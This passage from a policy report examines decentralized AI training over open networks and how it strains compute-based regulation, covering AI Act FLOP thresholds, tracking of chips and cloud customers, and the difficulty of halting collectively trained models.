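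Long would reply that projects like this depend on someone's generosity. Marin does depend on a donor, but Covenant-72B depended on token payments, and its developer left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled those payments.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and regulators can apply the threshold before anyone has tested the model. The approach works best if few organizations can reach the threshold and each knows how much compute it has used.

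The table shows how far open networks are from that level.

| Run or reference point | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B, as planned | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 |
| 20-fold growth from Consilience in one year | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |
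| One run at a site worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6,000 |

An open network could cross the AI Act's threshold long before it reached the frontier. Starting from March 2026, it would cross the threshold in one year at 20-fold annual growth, or in almost two years at the fivefold annual rate since INTELLECT-1. Its model would probably be weaker than one trained with the same compute in a single cluster, because splitting training across many copies of a model makes it less efficient.

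The threshold would be harder to apply to an open network than to a company. Covenant AI could only estimate its token count, and nobody knows the Teutonic contest's total compute. It's also unclear whether a regulator should count the contest's losing models. Today's networks have an identifiable organizer that could be held responsible for a run, but if a network had none, it would be unclear who has to report.

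Kryś and colleagues point out that if a developer rents chips from several cloud providers for one run, each provider sees only part of the compute. They call for better monitoring and for providers to share information about large customers.

### Oversight of sites and their owners

Other proposals rely on regulators being able to find where frontier training happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, notes that most assume large clusters in identifiable data centers and calls this assumption "increasingly fragile". It warns that frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. But distributed training includes both multi-site training by one company and training over open networks, which have very different consequences for oversight.

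If a company spreads a training run over several sites, regulators still know which company to question. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for frontier training, even counting all their sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The article adds that each site would still be too large to hide, and that connecting the sites would require conspicuous fiber construction.

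Google's four-region training run weakens the point about fiber, because it needed no more bandwidth than existing connections between data centers can provide. The five largest owners now hold an even larger share of the world's AI compute than in early 2024, which strengthens the point about ownership. Oversight of multi-site training can therefore rely on records of chips and customers, even if satellite images of individual sites become less informative.

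Kryś and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They use "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised" for community training without a central coordinator. They expect distributed training to strengthen the leading companies by letting them get around local power limits. They also expect export controls on chips to remain relevant, because low-communication methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce how many a frontier run needs.

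Reinforcement learning could complicate this picture because it needs less communication than pretraining, as an article in Transformer points out. Ege Erdil, a researcher quoted there, stresses how uncertain its effects are. Even in INTELLECT-2, where strangers' machines generated the rollouts, Prime Intellect ran the training cluster and the central servers, so a regulator could still have contacted the company.

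### What open networks would change

Open networks would be harder to oversee because the chips belong to many people, and possibly none of them owns enough to attract attention. Epoch AI concludes that these networks limit what regulation can achieve if enforcement depends on large data centers. Such enforcement can't reliably reach models small enough for an open network to train. At present, those are models like Covenant-72B, which roughly matches a model Meta released in 2023. Open networks will be able to train larger models as they grow, and better training methods will make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable.

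Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, has followed these networks for the same reason. He wrote in 2025 that much AI policy assumes only a few organizations can assemble enough compute to train powerful systems. Loose federations that pool their chips could change that. In *Import AI 439*, Clark (2026) calls internet training a "political technology" because it could give universities, governments and independent groups a way to compete with about five leading companies. He accepts that it may never match the frontier, but thinks its implications grow as it gets closer.

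Stopping a run or a model is also difficult. Long describes a "No-Off Problem" in which no single participant controls a collectively trained model, so no one can shut it down alone. Kryś and colleagues make the same point about a network whose machines coordinate directly with one another. They argue that ordinary open-weight models pose less of a problem because running one at a large scale still takes specialized chips, which are usually in data centers.

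A regulator could still have stopped the main runs so far, because each relied on a few central machines or services. But their developers want to remove these dependencies, and doing so would also remove the points where a regulator could intervene.

Long argues that open networks would still reduce the overall risk from frontier AI, because their development would be more transparent and more people would share control. Pluralis's plans make the gain in transparency less certain. If nobody can extract the complete model, outside researchers may find it harder to inspect than one whose weights they can download. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if open networks stay far behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime.

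Mueller makes a broader objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as the strongest skeptical position in the literature. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That may be true of AI in general, including small models that people can train on a few GPUs, but it is much less true of a run the size of Grok 4's. Such a run would take about 116,000 B200s working for 100 days, while Covenant-72B used fewer than 200 B200s at a time.
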